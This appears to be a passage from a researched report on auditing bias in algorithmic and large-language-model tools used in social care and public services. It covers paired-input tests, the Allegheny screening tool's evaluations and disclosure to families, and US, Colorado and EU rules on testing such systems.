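| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Gender, age, citizenship and parenthood, but not race | Caseworkers' flags and a trial run without consequences | None during the live pilot | Staff judgment that an application merited investigation |
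| UK Universal Credit advances model | Age, nationality, couple status and reported illness; too few answers on race | None in the 2025 assessment | None; staff review a random sample of low-risk requests to check for missed fraud | Staff refusal to pay the advance |

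## Testing language models used in public services

The systems covered so far all give an agency a score, a rank or a flag. A large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate new text, gives the agency a document instead. Most of Allegheny's tests need changes before they work on written documents.

### What agencies use the models for

Social workers mostly use LLMs for paperwork. CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar from a Scottish center for children's care, describes how Dumfries and Galloway Council uses Magic Notes. The product records and transcribes conversations, then drafts a record with action points. Staff use it for child planning meetings, first discussions of referrals and supervision sessions. The council has trained 1,100 staff, about 300 of whom use it regularly.

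The use of language models in public services is spreading quickly. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, cited on the UK charity CARE's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found AI transcription in social care at 85 local authorities. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists UK government projects that produce hospital discharge summaries and notes of council meetings.

Agencies are also trying the models on existing files. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some cases stayed open so long. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 to find case notes that showed whether families were meeting the goals in their service plans. The model could flag progress, but it missed developments that take social work training to recognize. The studies of benefit claims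 described below used sample questions and requests, not an agency's live service.

### What changes for an auditor

Two summaries of the same visit can both be accurate but leave different impressions. One might mention that a mother works nights, while the other mentions only the appointments she missed. An auditor therefore has to decide which differences matter before counting them.

A language model's text also changes from run to run. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites research in which six models, acting as clinical assistants, changed their chosen action in 2.5% to 23.7% of reruns of an identical prompt. The AFST, by contrast, gives the same score for the same inputs and model version.

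No default rule links a language model's summary to a decision, so one social worker may rely on it completely and another may never open it. Later events also rarely show whether the summary was right. An auditor can check it against the original notes, but a court's decision to remove a child a year later doesn't show whether the summary gave the right weight to a bruise.

#### Supplier updates

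Allegheny County knows the date of each change to the AFST, but an agency that uses an LLM through a supplier's online service may not know when or whether the model has changed. The company that makes the note-taking product can also rewrite the hidden instructions it sends to the model. An audit done in March may therefore not apply to the system in use in April.

The choice of model and settings can affect responses more than a patient's race does. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, varying settings such as whether the model reasoned before answering. For the same white male patients, the share of responses that chose the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

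An agency can check for changes in a model by keeping a private set of test notes and running them through it every month and after every announced update. If the results shift by more than they usually do between reruns, the agency should repeat the full audit. It can also ask the supplier for a fixed version, or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where it stays the same until someone replaces it. Moon and colleagues ran theirs locally because the case notes were so sensitive.

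### The paired-input test

In a paired-input test, an auditor gives a model two notes that are identical except for one protected trait, then compares the outputs. Because the auditor creates the only difference between the notes, they don't need data on later outcomes or have to assume that two groups of families are alike.

The auditor starts with real notes, which are messier than invented ones. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used assessments of older people's needs from a London local authority. Some notes stop making sense when the person's sex changes, so Rickman left out those that mentioned, for example, a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman then used Llama 3 to rewrite each remaining note with the sex changed, and kept only the pairs whose sentences still matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs.

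A change of race can be as small as one word. In this invented note from a home visit, the second version replaces "Black" with "white":

> Ms. Carter, a 29-year-old Black woman, lives with her son (7) and daughter (3). The school nurse reported that the son had missed three asthma appointments. Ms. Carter said she works nights and had overslept. The home was clean, with food in the fridge. The daughter had a bruise on her shin, which Ms. Carter said came from a fall. She agreed to rebook by Friday.

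Changing Ms. Carter's sex would be harder, because fathers raising two children alone are less common, and the test would mix the effect of sex with the effect of an unusual family situation.

The auditor runs both versions through the same model with the same instructions and settings, in a fresh session each time, and repeats this several times. Suppose one run produces these summaries:

- **Black version:** Son has missed three asthma appointments. Daughter has a bruise, which mother claims came from a fall. Mother agreed to rebook.
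- **White version:** Mother works nights and son has missed three asthma appointments. She will rebook by Friday. Daughter has a bruise from a fall.

A social worker who saw only one of them would probably approve it. A checklist of the facts in the note shows the differences.

| Fact in the note | Black version | White version |
|---|---|---|
| Three missed appointments | Kept | Kept |
| Mother works nights | Left out | Kept |
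| Clean home, food in the fridge | Left out | Left out |
| Bruise on daughter | Kept | Kept |
| Mother's account of the bruise | Reported as a claim | Stated as fact |
| Agreement to rebook | Kept, without the deadline | Kept |

The person filling in the checklist should not know which version a summary came from. Marking in advance which facts favor the family also helps, because omitting a clean home and omitting a bruise have opposite effects.

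#### Other ways to score the texts

Checklists take time, so large studies often use word counts instead. Rickman made lists of terms about physical health, mental health, appearance and subjective judgments, then counted how often each appeared in the summaries for men and women. For child welfare, an auditor could add the traits that *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) asked models to rate in girls of different races, including "mature", "defiant" and "does not need protection".

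Software that rates the tone of a text is quicker but less dependable. Rickman tested three such programs on the original notes before using any on the summaries. One gave different ratings to notes that differed only in the person's sex, so Rickman dropped it. The other two programs' ratings of the summaries were barely correlated (0.09).

Another method tests whether the differences would matter to a reader. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, removed all demographic words from each summary, then asked the model to approve or reject the request it described. If approval rates still differ between groups, the difference comes from the summaries' choice of facts or wording.

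#### Separating bias from random variation

One pair like the Carter summaries proves nothing, because the model's output varies between runs anyway. Young and Matthews recommend measuring the "noise floor", which is how often the output changes when the input doesn't. This check is necessary, but comparing the total number of changes can hide a bias in one direction.

Suppose an auditor runs 400 pairs and checks whether each summary keeps the parent's explanation. The model keeps it 95% of the time for the white version and 89% of the time for the Black version. If those chances are the same for every note, about 60 pairs will disagree. Running each note twice without changing it would produce almost as many disagreements, about 38 for the white version and 78 for the Black version, or 58 on average. Race would therefore seem to make no difference if the auditor compared only the total numbers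 of disagreements.

The direction of the disagreements tells a different story. Write *b* for the pairs in which only the white version keeps the explanation, here 42, and *c* for those in which only the Black version does, here 18. Then

difference in rates = (*b* − *c*) / 400 = 6 percentage points,

and McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, gives

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 24² / 60 = 9.6.

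Anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With random variation alone, *b* and *c* would be about equal.

### Sex differences in English care records

Rickman ran the 617 pairs through four models: BART and T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024. With six length limits for each, this produced 29,616 summaries. Gemma's summaries showed the most significant differences between men and women, and Llama 3's showed none.

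| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The average difference is small. Each column covers 3,702 summaries, so the men's versions had about one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries. But the gap was large in some pairs. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

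Gemma also tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes...") and men's by describing the person. Where the length limit was tight, these openings may have pushed out some of the health details. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any model had added one missing from the original, so invented diagnoses were not the main cause of the differences.

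Councils allocate care by need, so a summary that understates a woman's illness could lead to her getting less help. Rickman did not test whether this happens, and ran the models offline rather than in a council's live system. The statistical test for the health terms also treats every word as independent, even though each model produced six summaries per note, so it probably overstates the certainty. Llama 3's clean result may also be less reliable because Llama 3 had rewritten the notes that all four models summarized. Still, the comparison shows that two models of the same generation can summarize the same records very differently, and an agency could run the same comparison before choosing a supplier.

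### Studies of decisions and benefit claims

Huijzer and Chen found a much weaker effect in summaries. They worked with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security, and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 invented requests, such as applications for welfare, housing or a loan. They varied the applicant's age, sex and background in English and Dutch, using 176,400 prompts for the summaries alone. After they removed the demographic words, the summaries led to similar approval rates for every group, except for one age difference in GPT-3.5.

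This may conflict less with Rickman's results than it seems. The models were different, and the requests were short texts with deliberately balanced arguments, unlike a social worker's notes. A yes-or-no answer can also stay the same when a summary becomes vaguer about someone's illness, but that vagueness might affect how many hours of care a council decides to fund.

When the same models made the decisions directly, bias was easy to find. Both favored women, younger people and African Americans when the prompt stated those traits. In Dutch, GPT-4o's average probability of approval was 3.7 percentage points higher for African Americans than for European Americans. The gap was 19 points among requests without a nearly certain answer, but only 10 of the 70 requests were in this group. Telling the models to ignore demographics and reason step by step reduced the largest gaps by about 27% on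 average.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which tested 11 models on 19,800 outputs, also found that demographic details changed a call's priority mainly when its seriousness was unclear. An agency should therefore include many borderline notes in its test, since obvious cases can make a real bias look smaller.

Other careful tests have found no disparities. Young and Matthews gave models 56 pain cases, changing the patient's race and sex. In the larger of their two studies, none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They used two names for each group, because a single name may suggest age or class as well as race. But their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 points in opioid decisions, so null results should be reported with a margin of error.

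The format of the question can also produce a false result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a protocol for such audits, swaps the demographic trait and also reverses the order of the answer options, because models can favor an option for its position. An auditor who discards unusable answers may also miss bias if the model refuses more often for one group. In *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), a preliminary test of how models divide parenting time under Czech law, between 9% and 20% of each model's answers were unusable.

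### What paired tests miss

Changing one word leaves every other clue to race in place. If Ms. Carter's note also named her church, her street and her children's school, a model might associate those details with Black families in both versions, and the test would understate the effect of race. Changing all those details too would make the notes differ in substance.

The way people write can also hint at their demographics. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from people whose demographics were known and added the same new question to the end of each. Some questions gave all the facts needed to decide whether the user qualified for a US government benefit. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified than to tell men, although sex did not affect eligibility.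 A test that only swapped names would have missed this difference, though writing style may not explain all of it, because the conversations also differed in topic and some users may have stated their sex.

For transcription tools, errors can arise before there is any text to swap. In the CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to evidence that these tools do worse with some accents, speech impediments and people whose first language is not English. An auditor can compare a sample of recordings with their transcripts and calculate, for each group,

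word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken.

The auditor should also mark the errors that change the meaning, because losing the word "not" is worse than misspelling a street.

A faithful summary can also preserve bias already in the case notes. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) found that notes from a US agency reflected the perspective of the caseworkers who wrote them. If caseworkers describe Black parents more harshly, a model could pass a paired test and still repeat that harsher language in its summaries.

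Finally, staff can change the draft. Bruff's team conducted 39 interviews, mostly with social workers. Some checked every line, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors. One worker had deleted an invented passage about suicidal thoughts. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records.

### Measuring the effect on decisions

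An agency can study how staff edit drafts by storing the recording, where the law allows, along with the draft and the final record. Suppose the drafts contain five errors per 100 statements for both Black and white families. If staff correct 80% of the errors for white families and 60% for Black families, the final records will contain one error per 100 statements for white families and two for Black families. Studying edits this way is the closest equivalent to the study of the AFST's wrong scores.

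To learn whether the tool changes decisions, an agency needs some cases without it. If the tool summarizes old files, the agency could copy the Colorado trial and show the summary for a random half of families. Transcription is harder to test this way because using the tool in some cases may change how a worker takes notes in the others. The agency could instead randomize the order in which teams get access, but it would need more cases because families served by the same team tend to get similar decisions.

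| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A teams | Manual notes | AI drafts | AI drafts |
| Group B teams | Manual notes | Manual notes | AI drafts |

Suppose men initially get funded care 3 percentage points more often than women in both groups of teams. From April to June, the gap rises to 6 points in group A and 4 points in group B. The tool's estimated effect on the gap is the extra change in group A, (6 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 2 points. In a child welfare office, the outcome could be the share of referrals that staff screen in or the share of families offered services.

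The analysis should group families by whether their team had access to the tool, even if the worker didn't use it. Dumfries and Galloway lets staff choose whether to use the tool, and some social workers in Bruff's interviews said they would not use a recording device with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia. Comparing workers who used the tool with those who didn't would therefore mix the tool's effect with differences between the workers and between the people they serve.

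The agency should also keep the model version and the instructions unchanged until the trial ends. If the supplier later offers an update, the agency can give it to a randomly chosen half of the teams for a few months and compare the two versions.

Some authorities ban AI transcription in statutory proceedings. Those cases could serve as a comparison group, as CPS referrals do in Allegheny, as long as the ban doesn't change and the authority records the same types of outcomes for them as for cases where AI transcription is allowed.

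Agencies have done little of this so far. According to Bruff, most local evaluations concentrate on time saved, partly because councils buy the tools to cope with a shortage of staff. An agency could start with a smaller experiment, giving its own staff one summary from each of many paired notes and asking what they would decide. No real family would be at risk, though staff may read more carefully in a test than when they are busy. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking* (2026) used a similar method to study public attitudes. It surveyed 1,127 carers in England and randomly varied whether the scenario they read involved AI notes and whether a social worker checked them.

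### Allegheny tests with no equivalent

Several of the Allegheny studies depend on a numerical score or a cutoff, and ordinary summaries and transcripts have neither.

| Allegheny test | Why it doesn't carry over | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration and AUC by race | A summary doesn't state a probability that later events could confirm | Share of important facts kept, by group |
| Comparing children just above and below the default threshold | No cutoff triggers a decision | Random access to the tool |
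| Staff decisions compared with the score alone | The text doesn't recommend a decision | Readers' decisions based on the unedited draft |
| Retraining without some of the data | The agency can't remove data from a supplier's model | Comparing models or instructions |
| Scoring earlier cases in retrospect | Old visits have no recordings to transcribe | Summarizing old case files, where they exist |

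The outcome tests become possible again if an agency uses an LLM to make predictions. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, used records of 471 homeless people to predict the best housing each would reach by 2021, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing. They trained a version of Llama on some of the records and tested it on others. For each housing level, they took the people who had reached it and compared the model's accuracy for each group with its accuracy overall.

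| Information given to the trained model | Accuracy | Largest gap between a group and the overall rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Client records | 70.2% | 21 |
| Client records and case-note summaries | 68.6% | 10 |
| The same, with a prompt stressing earlier housing | 68.6% | 47 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that agencies can safely add case-note summaries to such predictions. That is a strong claim to base on a test set of only 15% of the records, or about 71 people. Because those people were divided among four housing levels and three racial groups, some of the rates must be based on only a few clients, and one or two predictions could account for much of the change from 10 points to 47.

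## Who commissions, sees and acts on an audit

An agency that rents a language model usually can't give an auditor the model's weights. Allegheny County could share the AFST's weights, and it did when the ACLU asked for them. But researchers who wanted case records had to get them from the county, which gave it a lot of influence over which audits were possible.

### Who paid, who asked and who published

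In 2014, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, the county invited proposals for a predictive model and chose a team led by Vaithianathan at Auckland University of Technology. According to the county's web page on the tool, evaluation began in 2015, before the launch, under two contracts. Hornby Zeller Associates examined how the county introduced the tool, and Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford examined its effects. By starting so early, the county gave up the option of commissioning an evaluation only if the results looked promising.

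| Study | Who paid | Who chose the questions | Who held the data | Who published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review, 2017 | The county's page names no payer | County | Not a study of case records | County, with a reply |
| Stanford evaluations, 2019 and 2023 | County | County set the topics | County | County, with its own summaries |
| Carnegie Mellon studies of staff decisions, 2020 and 2022 | No county payment reported | Researchers | County | Researchers, through academic conferences |
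| ACLU and HRDAG audit, 2023 | No county payment reported | Auditors | County | Auditors |
| Study of racial gaps, 2026 | Foundations, public agencies and a university institute | Authors, two of whom built the tool | County | Authors, in an academic journal |

Even the most independent auditors could study only what the county gave them. The ACLU team received no training records or live data for the model in use when the team published its findings.

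The ethics review came from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley. They found the tool ethically appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than the alternatives and not using the most accurate measure would raise its own ethical problems. An older version of the county's page calls their review independent, although one of the developers, Irene de Haan, worked at the same university as Dare. Their argument depends on the tool's accuracy, and the developers' first accuracy figures were too high, though only slightly for the model the county used.

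Rittenhouse and colleagues disclose their conflicts in detail. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein still work with the county on other projects and have interests in Social Data Analytics Ltd, a data consulting company. Rittenhouse, the lead author, had support from an ethics institute at the University of California San Diego. These disclosures are a reason for caution, but someone with no stake in the tool would need to repeat the analysis to find out whether the results are right. Researchers can apply to the county for the data. The choice of starting year would be worth checking first, since the 2022 draft used a later one and found no narrowing.

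The evaluators' conflicts of interest don't seem to have guaranteed favorable findings. Two of the tool's developers coauthored the 2018 audit that found the calibration gap. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press (AP) an unpublished analysis in which the developers found "no statistically significant effect" on the racial gap in investigations. The Pulitzer Center carries the AP's report, *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The Stanford reports were also cautious, and much of that caution disappeared only when the county summarized them. An evaluation contract should therefore let the evaluators publish their full report themselves, no later than the agency's summary.

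### What families could see

The county has published the developers' methodology, the first evaluations and its own replies to critics, including the AP and the author Virginia Eubanks. It also let likely critics examine the model's weights, which is unusually open.

Families saw much less. The AP reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the score. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh family lawyer, said many people don't know that the county uses a tool. Frank recalled that a judge demanded one family's score and the county resisted because it didn't want the number to influence the case. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former contractor for the child welfare agency, could read the original report and the decision to investigate but never saw the tool.

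Public explanations also need to be accurate. On its current page, the county describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal, which is only a proxy for harm. On the older page, the county correctly explained that higher scores meant a greater chance of placement outside the home.

A family that doesn't know its score, or which records produced it, has no practical way to contest it. The agency also loses a chance to correct its records. An auditor can find errors that affect thousands of cases, but a parent is much more likely to notice that a jail record belongs to a cousin with the same name. The county's early trouble with client identification numbers shows that such mix-ups are a realistic concern.

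Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, told the AP that giving parents their scores might discourage them from seeking services. Some parents might avoid treatment if they learned that it could raise their score. But treatment affects the score whether or not parents know that it does, so Dalton's concern is at least as much an argument against using treatment records as against disclosing scores.

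The county's concern about influencing judges is harder to answer, because if the score affected removals, they would be a less reliable check on the model. The county could still give parents a list of the records it used without the score, or disclose the score after the case closed.

Two Colorado counties told the AP they would be more open. Larimer County planned to share scores if it adopted its tool, and Thad Paul, a manager there, called it "unethical not to share the score with families". Douglas County promised to give scores to families who asked. But Anjana Samant of the ACLU said in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (late 2023) that the organization knew of no agency that told investigated parents their scores. Douglas County may not have kept its promise, or parents may not have known to ask.

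### Which findings led to changes

The tool was a response to a pre-launch analysis, which found that staff were closing 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The analysts probably used the model to measure risk. If so, the figures show that staff decisions differed from the model's scores, but not which were right.

Later findings had less predictable effects.

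| Finding or criticism | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| The re-referral score overrepresented Black children | Version 2 dropped it | Strong, because the developers gave this as a reason |
| Screeners sometimes saw the wrong score | The county fixed the fault | Strong |
| The first two commissioned evaluations | The county says it uses them to refine the model | Unclear, because Version 2 launched before the Stanford report came out |
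| Following the score alone would widen the racial gap | The county questioned the data, and the researchers reran the analysis | No known change to the tool |
| The ACLU's criticism of household scores | The county later raised the idea of showing several scores for different outcomes | None known |

The clearest changes in Allegheny addressed problems that the county or the tool's developers accepted as their own. For example, the developers removed public benefits data for technical reasons rather than as a concession to critics.

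Even the duration of the wrong scores is unclear. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied errors up to December 2017, but the county confirmed to the AP that the fault had continued for more than two years, which would mean it lasted until about the launch of Version 2. A public log of faults and fixes would settle such questions.

#### Oregon's decision

Outside criticism seems to have had more effect in Oregon, which had used a statewide screening tool inspired by Allegheny's since 2018. In 2022, after the AP's investigation, the state stopped using it because of concerns about racial equity. California had already abandoned a proposed tool after spending $195,273 developing the concept. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that concerns about racial equity contributed to that decision too.

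Neither the AP nor Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a measured disparity in Oregon's tool as the reason the state dropped it. A state can reasonably stop using a tool whose effects it doesn't understand, but withdrawing it doesn't show whether staff treat families more evenly without it. Researchers could find out by comparing racial gaps in screening before and after Oregon's staff lost access to the score, much as Rittenhouse and colleagues did for the tool's launch in Allegheny.

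Press reports also need checking. The county's older page links to a response by Carnegie Mellon researchers that addresses what the county calls inaccuracies in the AP's account of their work.

#### The Justice Department's inquiry

In January 2023 the AP reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the AFST could lead to discrimination against people with disabilities (published by WESA as *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, 2023). Two anonymous sources said the lawyers had urged them to file complaints and had cited the AP's earlier investigation when doing so. The department declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department.

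The county told the AP that disability-related data helped predict removals, and that it had sometimes dropped such data when it updated the model. It also said it knew of no concerns about these variables from past evaluations by research groups or from community feedback. The AP published that answer on January 31, eight days after the ACLU team asked the county to comment on a paper criticizing the use of behavioral health records. The county may have replied to the AP before it saw the paper.

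Frank filed one of the complaints for Andrew and Lauren Hackney. The county took their seven-month-old daughter into custody in 2021 after a hospital stay for dehydration and weight loss. Lauren Hackney has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew Hackney has lasting effects from a stroke. Frank told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said to the couple, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

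If that account is accurate, the score reached someone who should not have seen it under the county's rules. But the account is secondhand, and we can't tell from this case whether the tool caused the removal. Screeners might well have investigated a report about a dehydrated baby regardless of the score.

The legal dispute is about whether the county may use such records. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) bars governments from using screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein replies that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or on a computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. That the practice is common doesn't make it lawful. The ACLU's finding that these data add little accuracy may be more relevant.

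According to Frank, the Justice Department opened a formal investigation in February 2023. The department does not appear to have announced any outcome. An inquiry that ends without a public finding gives other agencies no guidance on whether they may use the same kinds of data.

### Who can require a test in the United States

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but for decades federal regulations also barred neutral criteria that had discriminatory effects. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce those regulations. A family in Allegheny County could complain to a federal agency about a racial gap but could not sue the county under Title VI over the gap alone.

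The federal government has since closed much of the remaining route for disparate impact claims. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from the Title VI rules for programs the department funds. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Children's Bureau oversees federal child welfare programs, did the same in July 2026. *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, a summary by LeadingAge, an association of aging services providers, concludes that people with such claims are now "effectively without recourse under Title VI".

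The Department of Justice argues that the old rules forbade conduct that Congress had allowed and pushed agencies to consider race in order to avoid liability. It also lists the cost of impact analyses as one of the rules' burdens. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), an advocacy group, objects that the rules let communities challenge harmful practices without proving intent.

The department's concern about racial balancing is weak when applied to measurement, because a county can calculate a racial gap without treating any family differently. It is also weak when applied to a model retrained without juvenile probation records, which still uses the same formula for everyone. The concern is stronger if an agency chooses a design specifically to change how many people of each race it flags, since an opponent could call that choice intentional discrimination.

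Agencies still have reasons to test. HHS says it will consider statistical disparities, alongside other evidence, when it looks for intentional discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between the December 2025 rule and July 2025 guidance in which the attorney general recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Other laws may prohibit more than Title VI does. LeadingAge notes that the Fair Housing Act still recognizes disparate impact, which could matter for a tool like the Allegheny Housing Assessment.

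#### Disability and federal AI rules

Disability law remains a more promising route for families. HHS left in place its rules under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination in federally funded programs. The ADA also applies to child welfare agencies. In a case that was not about an algorithm, the Department of Justice (2024) found that Arizona's child welfare agency had discriminated against parents with disabilities. In one example, the agency based its concerns about a mother on stereotypes and speculation rather than on specific things she had done.

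Almost all the Allegheny research is about race. An audit for disparate impact by disability would require data on which parents have disabilities, and public treatment records contain only part of this information. The ACLU's comparison of matched cases that differed only in a behavioral health flag comes closest to such a test.

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to test and monitor AI that has serious effects on people. The memorandum does not bind a county that runs its own child welfare office.

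#### Colorado's retreat from required assessments

States can pass their own requirements, but Colorado has withdrawn a broad one. Its 2024 AI Act would have created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops this duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

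The remaining provisions mostly concern notice and consumer rights. The law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including those about essential government services, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). But it may do little for families under investigation. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that an "adverse outcome" means reduced access to an opportunity or service, or worse terms. That definition probably covers losing a place in a housing program but doesn't easily cover being investigated for neglect.

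The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, if the state finishes its rules in time and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI doesn't delay it. Other states considering similar laws also face a federal task force set up to challenge state AI rules.

### The EU's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act creates broader duties for "high-risk" AI. As adopted in 2024, it requires developers to check their data for possible bias, and it requires many public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. It also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

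The duties for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including some used in public services, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

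The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether an AI system counts as high-risk. Putnam-Hornstein's description of the AFST as "advisory only" would therefore not settle whether it is high-risk in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission had set no timetable for adopting them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

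It is less clear which of the tools discussed so far the Act would cover. Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A model like Amsterdam's, which selected welfare applications for investigation, could well be covered. A tool that selects parents for investigation is a less obvious fit, because it doesn't decide whether they qualify for anything.

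Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. An agency that had avoided analyzing ethnicity for legal reasons might now be able to do so when testing for bias, though it would still have to collect the information.

### Owning a model and renting one

Allegheny County has the model's weights, the training records and a record of its staff's decisions, so it can let an outsider rebuild the model or rescore old cases. An agency that rents a model may have only its inputs and outputs. Once the supplier withdraws a version, the agency may not be able to test it.

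Owning a model also makes it harder for an agency to blame someone else for a design choice. The ACLU audit cites the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, who argue that agencies give up part of their policymaking role when they buy algorithms from outside developers. But an agency can own a model without its staff having shaped it. Bruce Noel, who oversaw Allegheny's call screeners, told the AP that his team had little input into the tool's development.

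Small counties may not be able to afford to build their own model. An ACLU lawyer suggested in 2022 that Allegheny had spent over a million dollars creating and maintaining the AFST. Sharing a model could make owning one more affordable, since Pennsylvania was then considering a statewide tool that would cost $520,000 to develop and implement. But a shared tool would expose every county to the same design mistakes.

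An agency that rents its system has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to give notice of updates, keep old versions available for testing and let outside auditors examine the system under confidentiality terms. It should also secure the right to publish the results without the supplier's approval. The most useful term for families may be a record of exactly which information the system used in each case, in a form the agency can print and hand to a parent.
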